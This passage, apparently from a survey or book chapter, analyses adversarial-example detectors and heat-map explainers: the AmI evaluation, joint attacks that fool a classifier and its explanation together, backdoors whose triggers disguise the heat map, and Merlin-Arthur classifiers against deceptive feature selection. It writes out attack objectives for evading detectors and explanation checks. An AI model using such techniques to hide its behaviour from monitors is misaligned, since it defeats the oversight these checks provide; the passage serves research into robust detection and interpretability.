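With $\beta = 5$, AmI rejected every image that had fooled the original network, including the three that had got through with $\beta = 60$. Ma and Ye cite those three images when they describe this as 100 percent detection, but the column of 1,320 supports that claim more strongly than they acknowledge.

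But the same column shows that the copy returned the correct person for only 437 of the 6,705 images. Of the 5,385 that the original network still recognised correctly, AmI rejected 92 percent, compared with 10 of 4,251 at the published setting. The formula for witnesses may explain this. With $\beta = 5$, a witness three standard deviations above the minimum grows by 60 percent instead of 20, and the distortion can build up from layer to layer. A copy that returned names at random would disagree with the original almost every time and so "detect" nearly every attack.

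All these images had been altered, though unsuccessfully, so the 92 percent is not a false-alarm rate for ordinary use. Ma and Ye do class such cases as false positives, but they give no figure for genuine photographs at $\beta = 5$ or at any of the values that matched the published rates. The omission is surprising because they criticise Tao and colleagues for overlooking false alarms, even though Tao and colleagues had reported them.

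The two columns are also hard to compare because their totals differ. Changing $\beta$ has no effect on the original network, yet that network is wrong for 13 images in one column and 1,320 in the other. The 2,441 images missing from the first column could account for the difference, but Ma and Ye don't explain why they are missing, so it is unclear how many of the 1,320 would have got past AmI at $\beta = 60$.

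Most importantly, Ma and Ye reran AmI on a fixed set of images and did not attack it again at the new setting. Carlini's procedure would have continued until the new copy agreed too. Since none of the 1,320 images got through, the chance per attempt is probably below about 0.23 percent, which implies a median of at least 300 attempts. That would be slower, but *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* points out that a defence is no more robust just because attacking it takes longer. An attacker also doesn't have to rely on luck, and could search directly for a photograph $x'$ that both networks assign to the same wrong person $t$:

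$$\max_{x'}\ \log p_1(t \mid x') + \log p_2(t \mid x')$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities from the original network and the copy, and every pixel of $x'$ is within 0.01 of its value in the real photograph. Neither Carlini nor Ma and Ye ran this attack, so AmI with $\beta = 5$ is untested against an attacker who knows the setting. Even without an attack, it may reject too many genuine photographs to be usable.

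### Tuning to an attack that has already happened

Whoever operates AmI has to choose $\beta$ before knowing which attack will come. Choosing 8 for patches and 19 for glasses assumes that someone has already identified the attack, in which case there would be little need for a detector. If $D(\beta, A)$ is the share of attack $A$ that AmI catches at a given setting, then

$$\max_\beta \min_A D(\beta, A) \ \le\ \min_A \max_\beta D(\beta, A)$$

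On the right, the defender chooses the best $\beta$ after seeing each attack, as in Ma and Ye's table. On the left, as in practice, the defender commits to one setting and the attacker then uses the attack that works best against it. The left side can be far smaller. Even the right side overstates the detector's performance because it places no limit on false alarms. A detector that rejects every photograph would score 100 percent on both sides.

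In ordinary machine learning, people tune a system on some examples and measure it on others of the same kind, so the score indicates how it will do on future examples. Attack images are different because an attacker makes new ones in response to the final setting. *Obfuscated Gradients* likens a last adaptive attack to the final run on test data. AmI's evaluation couldn't serve as that final test, because Tao and colleagues distribute their seven attacks as a folder of finished images, which stay the same whatever $\beta$ is. Testing another attack means pointing the program to a different folder. A slide in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* (2019) mocks the habit of tuning a defense until it scores well. Its few lines of code print "State-of-the-art" if the accuracy exceeds 0.96 and "Keep Tuning Hyperparameters" otherwise.

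A later case shows how such repairs can fail when someone attacks again. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, reduced a newly accepted defence to 0 percent accuracy by changing one line of the evaluation code. Its designers added a component to block the attack, and Carlini broke the new version with another one-line change. They then supplied a third version, about 300 lines different, which Carlini broke by disabling a single line. Each repair had dealt with the attack its designers knew about. This is a good reason not to accept a repair tested only on old attack images, though it doesn't prove that AmI at $\beta = 5$ would fall as easily.

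### When agreement is evidence

Agreement between two networks supports a prediction only to the extent that it is more common for genuine inputs than for attacks. By Tao and colleagues' figures, the networks agree on about 90 percent of genuine photographs and 6 percent of attacks, so agreement multiplies the odds that an image is genuine by 15. Carlini's attacker submits only images on which the networks agree, which raises the rate for attacks to 100 percent and makes agreement very slight evidence of an attack.

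AmI's two networks are also a poor check on each other because they share every weight. Even separately trained networks tend to fail on the same inputs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes this to the networks learning similar patterns in the data, which help predict the right class but are invisible to people and easy to disturb. This explanation also undermines AmI's premise. If a recogniser relies on such patterns for genuine faces too, a result that people can't explain in terms of eyes and noses isn't necessarily a sign of tampering, and suppressing the patterns will cause false alarms.

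Language models make many of the same mistakes without any attacker. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one large set of results, the two models picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. The overlap was greater for models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and for more accurate models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models made some of the same mistakes with high confidence, but the result is tentative because it is based on only 46 questions.

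The evidence is mixed on whether choosing a checker from a different model family reduces shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used probes, small classifiers that judge from a model's activations whether a claim is true. With one kind of probe, pairs from the same family agreed on a wrong verdict 8.4 percent of the time, and pairs from different families did so 8.9 percent of the time. With another kind, the figures were 9.8 and 8.9 percent.

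A more promising approach is to make the two networks rely on different features. *AlignFix* (Nirala, Tian and colleagues, 2025) pairs an ordinary image classifier with one trained on adversarial examples, because the two kinds of training lead networks to use different features. Nirala and colleagues report that checking whether the two classifiers agree works well against black-box attacks, in which the attacker can't see the networks' weights. Carlini's attacker had the weights of the original network, so these results don't cover that case.

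In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) do assume an attacker who knows everything. Their second network, the verifier, also starts as a copy of the classifier, but they then train it on images designed to fool both networks at once. The system rejects an image if the verifier gives too low a probability to the classifier's chosen class. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, it caught 39 percent of attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and 47 percent on another set. In nearly every test, four detectors based on the classifier's own confidence or activations missed at least 97 percent of the attacks aimed at them.

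Nearly all of the verifier's advantage came from training it on attacks. Without this training, it missed 99.8 percent of the attacks on CIFAR-10. To make the training attacks harder to detect, Vashagh and Razavi-Far also used patterns of activations typical of genuine members of each class, an idea close to AmI's witnesses. Without these patterns, the verifier was better at detecting attacks but slightly less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images.

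All the training attacks had limited how much any single pixel could change. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far instead limited the total change across the image, detection on CIFAR-10 fell from 39 to 2.7 percent, less than the share of clean images that the system rejects by mistake. On the dataset where detection had been 47 percent, it rose to 62 percent. They do not explain the difference.

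## A trained heat-map explainer attached to an image classifier

A heat map shades the parts of a photograph that supposedly led a classifier to its answer. A person then decides whether the shading makes sense, whereas in AmI a program compares the two networks.

*Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) gives an example of why a heat map could be useful. If polar bears are the only class photographed in snow, a classifier can recognise them perfectly by detecting snow and ignoring the bears. Its accuracy would not reveal this, but a map that shaded the snow would. Earlier methods found the important region by hiding parts of the image and rerunning the classifier, usually more than a hundred times per photograph. Dabkowski and Gal instead trained a second network to predict the region in one pass, and it can produce about 100 maps a second.

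### Training a network to mark the evidence

The explainer receives a photograph $X$ and a class $c$, and returns a mask $M$ with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. During training, a program uses the mask to blend the photograph with a substitute image $A$:

$$\Phi(X,M) = X \odot M + A \odot (1-M)$$

The photograph remains where the mask is 1, and the substitute replaces it where the mask is 0. The finished classifier then scores the blended image, and the explainer adjusts its own weights to lower

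$$\lambda_1 R + \lambda_2 S - \log p_c(X_{\mathrm{marked}}) + \lambda_3\, p_c(X_{\mathrm{rest}})^{\lambda_4}$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability the classifier gives class $c$. $X_{\mathrm{marked}}$ is the blended image that keeps only the marked region, and $X_{\mathrm{rest}}$ keeps everything else. $R$ measures how much neighbouring mask values differ, so it penalises ragged masks, and $S$ is the average mask value, so it penalises large ones. The $\lambda$s are fixed settings. The third term is high if the classifier cannot recognise the class from the marked region alone, and the last is high if it can still recognise the class from everything else. These two terms turn the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests for marked words into a training goal.

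Suppose the classifier recognises polar bears by the snow. If the explainer marks the bear, the classifier fails on the marked region and succeeds on the rest, so both terms are high. If it marks the snow, both terms are low. This explainer has to learn what the classifier responds to, whereas the bird explainer was rewarded without anyone running the classifier.

Masking can also add evidence that was not in the photograph. Filling the hidden area with green might suggest grass, and therefore a giraffe. A finely patterned mask can also work as an adversarial example. Dabkowski and Gal show one that left a photograph of a tabby cat looking almost unchanged but stopped the classifier from recognising it. To make it harder for the explainer to exploit these effects, they randomly vary the image that fills the hidden area. Half the time they use a blurred copy of the photograph, and otherwise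 a random colour with noise. They concede that the explainer could still learn harmful masks in theory.

When the researchers always supplied the correct class during training, the explainer ignored the class and marked whatever object dominated the picture. They therefore supplied a wrong class 30 percent of the time and penalised any marking in those cases. When given the class "street sign" and a photograph without one, the trained explainer marked nothing. This behaviour would be useful if an attacker made the classifier call a dog a cat, because an explainer given the class "cat" should return a blank map.

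Dabkowski and Gal tested the maps on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, by drawing a box around each marked region and comparing it with boxes drawn by people. For ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, the box missed the object in 36.7 percent of cases. A box always placed in the centre missed it in 46.3 percent, and a network trained on human boxes missed it in 34.3 percent. These are good results for finding objects, but they are weak evidence of faithfulness, because a faithful map for the classifier that relied on snow would shade the snow and be scored as an error.

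Once training ends, the explainer no longer uses the classifier. Each map is a prediction of what the classifier probably relied on, made from the photograph and the class. Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that the explainer may have biases of its own.

### Attacking the classifier and the map together

The security argument for heat maps is that an attack that changes the predicted class will usually change the map too, and a person will notice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, found some support for this when the attacker ignores the explainer. An ordinary attack on ResNet-50 changed the trained explainer's map by an average of 0.22 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap between the old and new marked regions was only 0.29, where 1 is a perfect match.

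They then gave the attacker the weights of both networks and a second goal. The attacker chooses a wrong class $c_t$ and a target map $m_t$, and looks for an altered photograph $x$ that minimises

$$\ell_{\mathrm{prd}}(f(x), c_t) + \lambda\, \ell_{\mathrm{int}}(g(x;f), m_t)$$

The first term measures how far the classifier $f$ is from returning the wrong class, and the second measures how far the explainer's map $g$ is from the target map $m_t$. No pixel may change by more than 0.031. The natural choice for $m_t$ is the map of the unaltered photograph, so that the shading stays where a person would expect it.

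These two terms were often not enough against the trained explainer. Much of its map depends on its encoder, the part that converts the photograph into features before the rest of the network draws the mask. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a term that pushes the encoder's output towards what it would be for the wrong class, so that, in effect, both networks find a cat where the dog is.

With this addition, the attack succeeded on all 1,000 test photographs, and the classifier was almost certain of the wrong class. The trained explainer's map changed by only 0.01 per pixel, and its overlap with the original map was 0.93.

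Zhang and colleagues also attacked three methods that compute a map without a trained second network. The gradient method measures how much a tiny change in each pixel affects the class probability. A class activation map, or CAM, combines activations from one of the classifier's last layers. Mask search looks for a small region whose removal lowers the class probability, and repeats the search for each photograph. The table gives the average change in the map for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and for a classifier that diagnoses skin lesions.

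| Method | Success of joint attack, ImageNet | ImageNet: ordinary → joint attack | Skin lesions: ordinary → joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained explainer | 100% | 0.22 → 0.01 | 0.15 → 0.02 |
| Gradient | 100% | 0.10 → 0.04 | 0.19 → 0.06 |
| CAM | 100% | 0.22 → 0.05 | 0.25 → 0.06 |
| Mask search | 98% | 0.28 → 0.09 | 0.23 → 0.08 |

The trained explainer was the easiest to deceive by this measure. Success rates were similar for DenseNet-169, a classifier with a different design, at between 96 and 100 percent. The skin classifier came from a strong entry in a 2018 competition to sort images of lesions into seven diagnoses. A doctor would have struggled to catch tampering from its heat maps, because the maps for attacked images looked like those for genuine ones.

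These numbers compare each map with the original photograph's map. A doctor checking a submitted image wouldn't have the original and would have to recognise a strange map without it, so the comparison probably makes detection look easier than it is. The attacker's access to both networks is a stronger assumption, but later researchers have relaxed it. *Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2023) describes a joint attack on classifiers and CAM that doesn't need the networks' gradients, and reports a high success rate.

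Adding an ordinary detector didn't solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues tried feature squeezing, the detector that Tao and colleagues had compared with AmI. One version, which smooths the image locally, caught 99.0 percent of the joint attacks on the trained explainer. After they adapted the attacks by adding a term for the detector to the attacker's objective, this version caught 3.4 percent, and the map still changed by only 0.02. Three other versions caught between 14 and 29 percent of the adapted attacks.

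### Why the map can look right when the answer is wrong

If the map showed everything that determined the prediction, an attacker could not choose the map and the prediction separately. Zhang and colleagues tested this by trying to force a random wrong class together with a map of a randomly placed rectangle or circle. The attack on the trained explainer again succeeded every time. The resulting maps differed from the target shape by 0.07 per pixel and from the original map by 0.49. The attack could also give a photograph one wrong class and a map taken from a photograph of another class.

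Zhang and colleagues call this the prediction-interpretation gap, and suggest that it exists because each method captures only part of the classifier's behaviour. The gradient method measures only the effect of tiny changes, and mask search measures only the effect of removing regions. An attacker therefore only has to make the part that the method captures look normal. They offer this explanation as speculation, but it is convincing for the trained explainer, which draws its map from its own encoder and from patterns in its training photographs. An attacked photograph may not follow those patterns.

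A heat map also doesn't show what the classifier identified in the shaded region. Suppose an attacker changes the pixels of a dog's face so that the classifier detects a cat's face there. A map that shades the face is correct about the reason for the prediction, as far as a location can express one, even though the prediction is wrong. A perfectly faithful map could therefore fail to reveal the attack.

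### Several explainers, or one trained on attacks

An attack designed for one method often fails against another. When Zhang and colleagues ran mask search on photographs that fooled the trained explainer, mask search's map changed by 0.20, compared with 0.28 for an ordinary attack that ignored heat maps. Attacks on mask search changed the trained explainer's map by 0.74, more than three times as much as an ordinary attack did. A defender could run several methods and check whether any of their maps reveals the attack.

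The protection was uneven, though. Attacks designed for CAM changed the trained explainer's map by 0.13, about 40 percent less than an ordinary attack did. The methods can also disagree about genuine photographs, so disagreement alone is not a reliable alarm. And an attacker who knows which methods the defender uses can include all of them:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{prd}}(f(x), c_t) + \sum_k \lambda_k\, \ell_{\mathrm{int}}(g_k(x;f), m_k)$$

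Each explainer $g_k$ adds a requirement, so a suitable photograph may be harder to find. Zhang and colleagues raised this possibility but left testing it to future work. Their transfer results cover only attackers who didn't know about the other explainers. *Interpretability is a Kind of Safety* (2023) builds a full defence on the idea, called X-Ensemble, which uses information from several explainers to flag attacked images, then tries to repair a flagged image before classifying it. An attacker who knew the system would again target the whole combination.

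Zhang and colleagues did test another remedy, which was to train the explainer on joint attacks. If $\mathcal{A}(x)$ is the attacked version of a photograph $x$, the explainer also tries to lower

$$-\|g(x) - g(\mathcal{A}(x))\|_1$$

which rewards it for drawing a very different map when someone has attacked the image. The retrained explainer drew nearly the same maps as before for genuine photographs. For attacked ones, its maps were now easy to tell apart from the originals. It also reacted more strongly when random noise caused the classifier to make mistakes, which suggests that it had learned something about the classifier's failures in general.

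This is encouraging, but the test used the same kind of attack as the training. The training also rewards any change in the map, whether or not the new map shows what the classifier relied on. An explainer could therefore score well by recognising traces of a familiar attack and shading an arbitrary corner of the map. That would make it useful for detecting this attack without making its maps more faithful.

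### Comparing the maps for two classes

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, argue that joint deception looks easy partly because earlier researchers compared maps for only one class. An attack that turns a monkey into a fish weakens the evidence for "monkey" and strengthens the evidence for "fish", so both maps should change. They therefore measure

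$$D(x,x') = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|I(x,y)-I(x',y)\|_1 + \|I(x,y')-I(x',y')\|_1\big)$$

where $I(x,y)$ is the map for class $y$, $y$ is the true class and $y'$ is the attacker's. The double bars add up the sizes of the changes across the whole map. For methods whose map values add up to the classifier's score for the class, they prove that any successful attack must satisfy

$$D(x,x') \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f_y(x) - f_{y'}(x)\big)$$

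Here $f_y$ is the raw score, before the classifier converts scores into probabilities. Suppose the original photograph scores 9 for "monkey" and 3 for "fish". For the prediction to change, the gap of 6 has to close. The attacker might lower "monkey" to 6 and raise "fish" to 6, or change only one score by 6. Since each map adds up to its score, the changes in the two maps total at least 6 in every case, so $D$ is at least 3 regardless of how much the attacker changes the pixels.

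For one photograph of a monkey, the "monkey" maps from before and after an ordinary attack had a correlation of 0.48, and the "fish" maps had a correlation of 0.50. An attack designed to preserve only the "monkey" map raised its correlation to 0.71 but lowered the "fish" correlation to 0.41. An attack designed to preserve both maps gave correlations of 0.52 and 0.54, only slightly higher than those from the ordinary attack.

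The proof is sound, but it is of limited help to a person looking at a heat map. It covers CAM and one refined gradient method, but not Dabkowski and Gal's explainer, whose mask values need not add up to any score. Its result is weak when the classifier was already unsure. It also applies to the raw map values, but software usually rescales a map before displaying it. If every value in the "monkey" map fell by a third, the rescaled picture would look the same. Most importantly, computing $D$ requires the original photograph.

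Boopathy and colleagues use the measure during training, when the original image is available. They train the classifier to keep its maps stable when someone alters the image. Because a defender doesn't know which wrong class an attacker will choose, they weight the other classes by the classifier's probabilities. On CIFAR-10, under attacks of the size used in training, this classifier was right 27 percent of the time. Standard training on adversarial examples reached 17 percent, and a version that used the map for only one class reached 6.5 percent. They also tested a smaller network on five kinds of attack that had not appeared in training, and their method did slightly worse than standard adversarial training on four of them.

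So a good measure of map changes can make the classifier harder to fool, though the classifier still failed on most attacked images. This benefit is separate from helping a person detect an attack. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) also criticises maps that consider only one class, and proposes a map based on the classifier's full decision. To test this map, the paper describes classifiers trained to produce misleading maps that point to the edges of the image.

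### Defences that help a different attacker

Noppel and Wressnegger's *SoK*, a 2024 survey of attacks on explanations, distinguishes three aims: changing the prediction while preserving the explanation, changing the explanation while preserving the prediction, and changing both. The attacker may alter the input, the model or the entire system around it. For example, a company that controls the system could make decisions with a biased model and show customers explanations computed from an unbiased one.

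*eXIAA* (2025) is an attack that changes the heat map without changing the prediction. Given a photograph of a dog, it finds the classifier's second-ranked class, such as "cat". It then uses the same heat-map method to find the most important parts of a cat picture, and blends them faintly into the dog picture.

One defence is to make maps stable, so that small changes to an image cannot move the shading. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that this helps attacks like Zhang and colleagues', which keep the map the same while changing the prediction. A defender could instead require the map to change sharply whenever the class does, but that would help an attacker who wants to disrupt both the map and the prediction. A few formal guarantees exist for explanations, such as proofs that a gradient map stays constant in a small region around an image. These guarantee stability, so they don't ensure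 that the map will expose a wrong prediction.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) found that adversarial training made heat maps sparser and less sensitive to small changes in the image, but the maps could still change when the prediction did not. Smoothing the activations in one of the classifier's middle layers reduced both kinds of instability. In a study with 65 participants, people found the smoothed maps more sufficient and trustworthy. This may be an improvement for someone debugging a classifier. But neither stability nor people's trust shows that a map would reveal a joint attack, and people may be slower to question a map they find trustworthy.

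### Backdoors that disguise the explanation

An attacker who controls training can build the deception into the classifier, so that no one has to compute a new attack for each photograph. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, start with a finished classifier and continue training it on ordinary images and on images that contain a small trigger. The loss for each image is

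$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{CE}(x,y;\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{dsim}\big(h(x;\theta),\, r_x\big)$$

The first term measures the error in the predicted class. For images with the trigger, the attacker sets the "correct" class to the one they want. The second term measures how much the classifier's heat map $h$ differs from a map $r_x$ that the attacker chose. For ordinary images, $r_x$ is the original classifier's map, so nothing appears to have changed.

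For images with the trigger, the attacker can choose a misleading map, which Noppel and colleagues call a *red herring*. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a square trigger that covered 1.6 percent of each image. The altered classifier labelled at least 99.6 percent of the triggered images "automobile" with every combination of three heat-map methods and three misleading maps. Its accuracy on clean images stayed between 91 and 92 percent, compared with 91.9 percent before. One map was a blurry, random-looking pattern meant to make an analyst conclude that the heat-map method had failed and set the image aside.

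In the *full disguise* version, the attacker makes the manipulated classifier produce the same heat map as the original. The prediction changes, but the map shows no sign of the trigger. Noppel and colleagues report that this also defeats detectors that search heat maps for triggers. Full disguise would not help hide malware, because the map would still highlight the malicious parts of a program classified as harmless. Against an Android malware detector, they instead used a red herring attack, which made the map highlight harmless features of the program.

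The heat maps in these experiments came directly from the classifier's weights, so retraining the classifier could change them. A trained explainer has its own weights, so to control its maps as well, an attacker would probably have to tamper with its training or design a trigger that fools both networks. Someone who obtains both networks from the same untrusted source has no protection against such an attack.

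Heat maps can expose backdoors that weren't designed to evade them. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022) found that in vision transformers, a newer type of image network, the map clearly highlighted the trigger. Covering the highlighted region made the attack succeed less often. This worked less well for the older convolutional networks.

A defender can clean a suspicious classifier without relying on its heat maps. Fine-pruning, for example, alternates between removing parts of the network and retraining it, which requires a set of images that the defender knows to be clean. Noppel and Wressnegger expected fine-pruning to also remove backdoors that disguise the explanation, but in 2024 they knew of no study of cleaning methods designed for such backdoors.

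## A classifier trained against an explainer that tries to mislead it

Most of the attacks described so far came after training. Chang and colleagues had already included an opponent, their rival selector, in training, but their proof assumed that words were independent of one another and gave no figure for how informative the rationales would be. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024; first posted in 2022) dropped that assumption and derived such a figure, although it depends on two quantities that are hard to measure.

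The Merlin-Arthur classifier is named after a protocol in complexity theory in which Merlin, a powerful but untrustworthy prover, sends a proof to Arthur, a verifier with limited means. In the classifier, Arthur is the predictor, and Merlin and Morgana are selectors that each take the whole input and pass a few of its features to Arthur, such as a small set of pixels. Merlin selects features to lead Arthur to the correct class, and Morgana selects features to lead it to a wrong one. Arthur's input doesn't indicate which selector sent the features, and Arthur can answer "Don't know!" instead of naming a class.

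*Completeness* is the probability that Arthur returns the correct class from Merlin's features. *Soundness* is the probability that Morgana's features do not lead Arthur to a wrong class, so an abstention counts as a success. Anyone with labelled test data can estimate both. They have to be read together, because an Arthur that always abstains has perfect soundness but zero completeness.

Arthur's training lowers

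$$(1-\gamma)\big[-\log A_c(z)\big] + \gamma\big[-\log\big(A_c(\hat z) + A_0(\hat z)\big)\big]$$

where $z$ stands for Merlin's features and $\hat z$ for Morgana's. $A_c$ is the probability that Arthur gives to the correct class, and $A_0$ is the probability of "Don't know!". Merlin tries to lower the first bracket, and Morgana tries to raise the second. The setting $\gamma$ determines how much Morgana counts, and Wäldchen and colleagues chose values above 0.5.

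### Why a punctuation code stops paying

Suppose Merlin tries the simplest form of leakage, passing on a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. Nearly every review contains both marks, so Morgana can pass on a full stop from a negative review. If half the reviews are positive, a lone full stop reaches Arthur as often from Morgana as from Merlin. When Arthur gives "positive" the probability $p$ on seeing it, the average cost is

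$$(1-\gamma)(-\log p) + \gamma\,(-\log(1-p))$$

which is lowest at $p = 1-\gamma$. Without Morgana, $\gamma$ is 0, so Arthur can safely set $p$ to 1 and the code works perfectly. With $\gamma = 0.67$, Arthur's best choice is $p = 0.33$, which leaves Merlin with a loss of 1.11. Merlin does better with "lovely creamy foam", because Morgana will seldom find that phrase in a review of an ugly beer. If Arthur can then afford a probability of 0.9, Merlin's loss falls to 0.11.

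Codes based on position or length fail for the same reason. Zheng and colleagues' selector marked one word for "positive" and two for "negative", but Morgana can mark one word or two in any text.

Morgana also limits the dominant selector, which decides on "negative" because of "Iran" and then passes on "disappointed". If Arthur takes "disappointed" as proof of a negative review, Morgana can mislead Arthur by passing on the same word from the favourable review of the film about Iran. Arthur can therefore rely on the word only if it is rare in positive reviews. Training against Morgana pushes Merlin towards words that are good evidence in themselves, but it doesn't show why Merlin chose them, and Merlin may still have picked "disappointed" because of "Iran".

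*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a third network that reads the leftover words, a weaker remedy in this respect. Wäldchen and colleagues constructed four film reviews in which the selector uses the word "The" as a private signal for negation. The predictor classifies all four correctly, and predictions from the leftover words are no better than guessing, so the third network does not detect the problem. But each selected phrase occurs once in a positive review and once in a negative one, so Morgana could mislead the predictor by selecting the same phrase from the review of the opposite class.

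### What the guarantee is about

The theorems concern the *precision* of the selected features. If 95 of every 100 reviews that contain a phrase are positive, the phrase has a precision of 0.95 as evidence for "positive". Let $\mathrm{Pr}(M)$ be the average precision of Merlin's selections. When the two classes are equally common, learning the class is worth one bit of information, and the selected features carry on average at least

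$$1 - H_b(\mathrm{Pr}(M)), \qquad H_b(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. An average precision of 0.95 guarantees 0.71 bits, and a precision of 0.5 guarantees nothing.

For most data, nobody can measure precision directly. A piece of a photograph that is large enough to identify the class will probably not occur in a second photograph, so there are no repeats to count. The theorems provide a way to infer precision from completeness and soundness instead.

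Wäldchen and colleagues use 14 imaginary pictures to show that if Arthur fails on a share $\epsilon$ of the data, the average precision can be below $1-\epsilon$. I call the classes A and B here.

| Number of pictures | Content of each picture | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | One fish, different each time | A |
| 1 | All six fruits | A |
| 6 | One fruit, different each time | B |
| 1 | All six fish | B |

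Merlin passes on a fish for class A and a fruit for class B, and Arthur answers A when he gets a fish and B when he gets a fruit. This works for the 12 pictures with a single item. The picture of six fruits belongs to class A but contains no fish, so Merlin has nothing useful to pass on, and Morgana can pass on a fruit to get the answer B. The strategy fails in the same way on the picture of six fish. Arthur fails on 2 of 14 pictures, so completeness and soundness are both 6/7, or about 86 percent.

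But one of the fish, say a trout, appears alone in a picture from class A and again among the six fish in class B. Knowing that a picture contains the trout therefore doesn't help predict the picture's class. The same is true of every other fish and fruit, so the average precision is 0.5 and the rationales give no information about the class.

Wäldchen and colleagues can prove only a more limited result from the failure rate alone. If the best possible Arthur, facing the best possible Morgana, fails on a share $\epsilon$ of the data, then Merlin's features have a precision of exactly 1 on some subset containing at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of the data. In the example, this subset consists of the 12 pictures with a single item, among which the trout occurs only in class A. Someone who receives only the trout can't tell whether it came from one of those 12 pictures, so the guarantee is of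 limited use to them.

### A bound with two unknown numbers

The example works because the fish are spread over six pictures in class A and crowded into a single picture in class B. Wäldchen and colleagues call this *asymmetric feature correlation* and measure it with a number, $\kappa$. The trout is in all the class B pictures that contain fish, since there is only one, and in one sixth of those in class A. The ratio of these shares is 6, so $\kappa = 6$. For a whole dataset, $\kappa$ is the value for the worst possible set of features.

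A second theorem then covers all the data and allows all three networks to be imperfect:

$$\mathrm{Pr}(M) \ge (1-\epsilon_c) - \frac{r\,\epsilon_s}{(1-\epsilon_c) + r\,\epsilon_s/B}, \qquad r = \frac{\kappa}{\alpha}$$

Here $\epsilon_c$ is the completeness error and $\epsilon_s$ the soundness error, each taken for the class where it is worse. $B$ is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. $\alpha$ is Morgana's *relative success rate*. It is defined only over inputs that contain a feature Merlin could have used successfully, and compares how often Morgana misleads Arthur on those from the wrong class with how often Merlin succeeds on those from the right class.

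In the fish and fruit example, both errors are 1/7, $\kappa$ is 6, and $\alpha$ and $B$ are 1. The bound is 5/14, or 0.36, which is correct but below the true precision of 0.5. With 999 fish and 999 fruits instead of six of each, completeness and soundness would both be 99.9 percent, but the rationales would still be worthless.

The effect of the unknown numbers is easy to see with two equally common classes and an error of 1 percent for both completeness and soundness:

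| $\kappa/\alpha$ | Guaranteed precision | Guaranteed information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.86 bits |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.53 bits |
| 100 | 0.49 | None |

The same excellent test results can therefore support a strong guarantee or none at all. Crowded features in the dataset weaken the bound as much as a Morgana that rarely finds what it should.

Nobody can currently calculate $\kappa$ for a realistic dataset, but Wäldchen and colleagues prove that it cannot exceed the number of different features in a single input. For cut-outs of a fixed size, that is roughly the number of pixels, which is 784 for a small handwritten digit. With this limit, the theorem guarantees something useful only if the soundness error is well below 1 in 784. If any set of pixels counts as a feature, the limit is $2^{784}$, which is too large to be useful.

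Wäldchen (2023), in *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection*, argues that Merlin and Arthur might be unable to find a dangerous set of features even if one exists. In the proof, Merlin and Arthur collude to use as many uninformative features as possible while giving Morgana few chances to mislead Arthur. Doing this optimally is at least as hard as searching a large social network for the group of a given size with the most friendships among its members. That problem is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm solves every case unless a widely believed conjecture is false. Under a further conjecture, no fast algorithm can guarantee coming within a factor of about $m^{1/8}$ of the worst deception, where $m$ is the number of possible features.

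This offers only limited reassurance. With 100 million possible features, $m^{1/8}$ is only 10, so the result doesn't exclude an algorithm that always achieves a tenth of the worst deception. An NP-hard problem can also be easy in particular cases, and in the fish-and-fruit pictures the deceptive strategy is obvious. Wäldchen cautions that the results do not yet rule out deceptive selection.

### When Morgana is too weak

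The other unknown, $\alpha$, depends on how well Morgana searches. A table with 14 columns has only 3,432 possible selections of seven columns, so a program can try them all. Images have too many possible selections for this, so Morgana has to be an optimisation program or another trained network. The theorem requires Morgana only to be about as good as Merlin at finding the kind of feature Merlin selects, not to find every misleading selection.

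Wäldchen and colleagues give an example where this fails. Suppose each image in class A is black except for ten bright pixels whose values add up to a fixed total. For each of these images, class B has one that contains the same ten pixels among hundreds of other bright ones. Merlin shows Arthur the ten pixels for class A and any eleven bright pixels for class B. Arthur chooses class A if he sees ten pixels whose values add up to the total and class B if he sees eleven, and he is always right.

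The ten pixels reveal nothing about the class, since they occur in both. To exploit this, Morgana would have to find them among the hundreds in the class B image, which is another NP-hard problem. Merlin can find them easily because the class A image contains nothing else. A practical Morgana would almost always fail, so the measured soundness would be nearly perfect even though the rationales are uninformative. The example is artificial, and Wäldchen and colleagues expect real data to behave better, but a soundness score alone can't show whether it does.

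### Handwritten digits and a biased employer

Wäldchen and colleagues tested their bound on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using only two digits at a time. The images are so simple that the same selected pixels recur in several of them, so precision can be estimated by counting. One selection from a 4 recurred in 13 images, all 4s, and one from a 2 recurred in 16, all 2s.

The measured precision was always above the bound, which Wäldchen and colleagues calculated by assuming that $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ have moderate values. The gap was small when Merlin could pass on many pixels and large when it could pass on very few. This is evidence that the assumption holds for pairs of digits, but they say it needs testing on more datasets.

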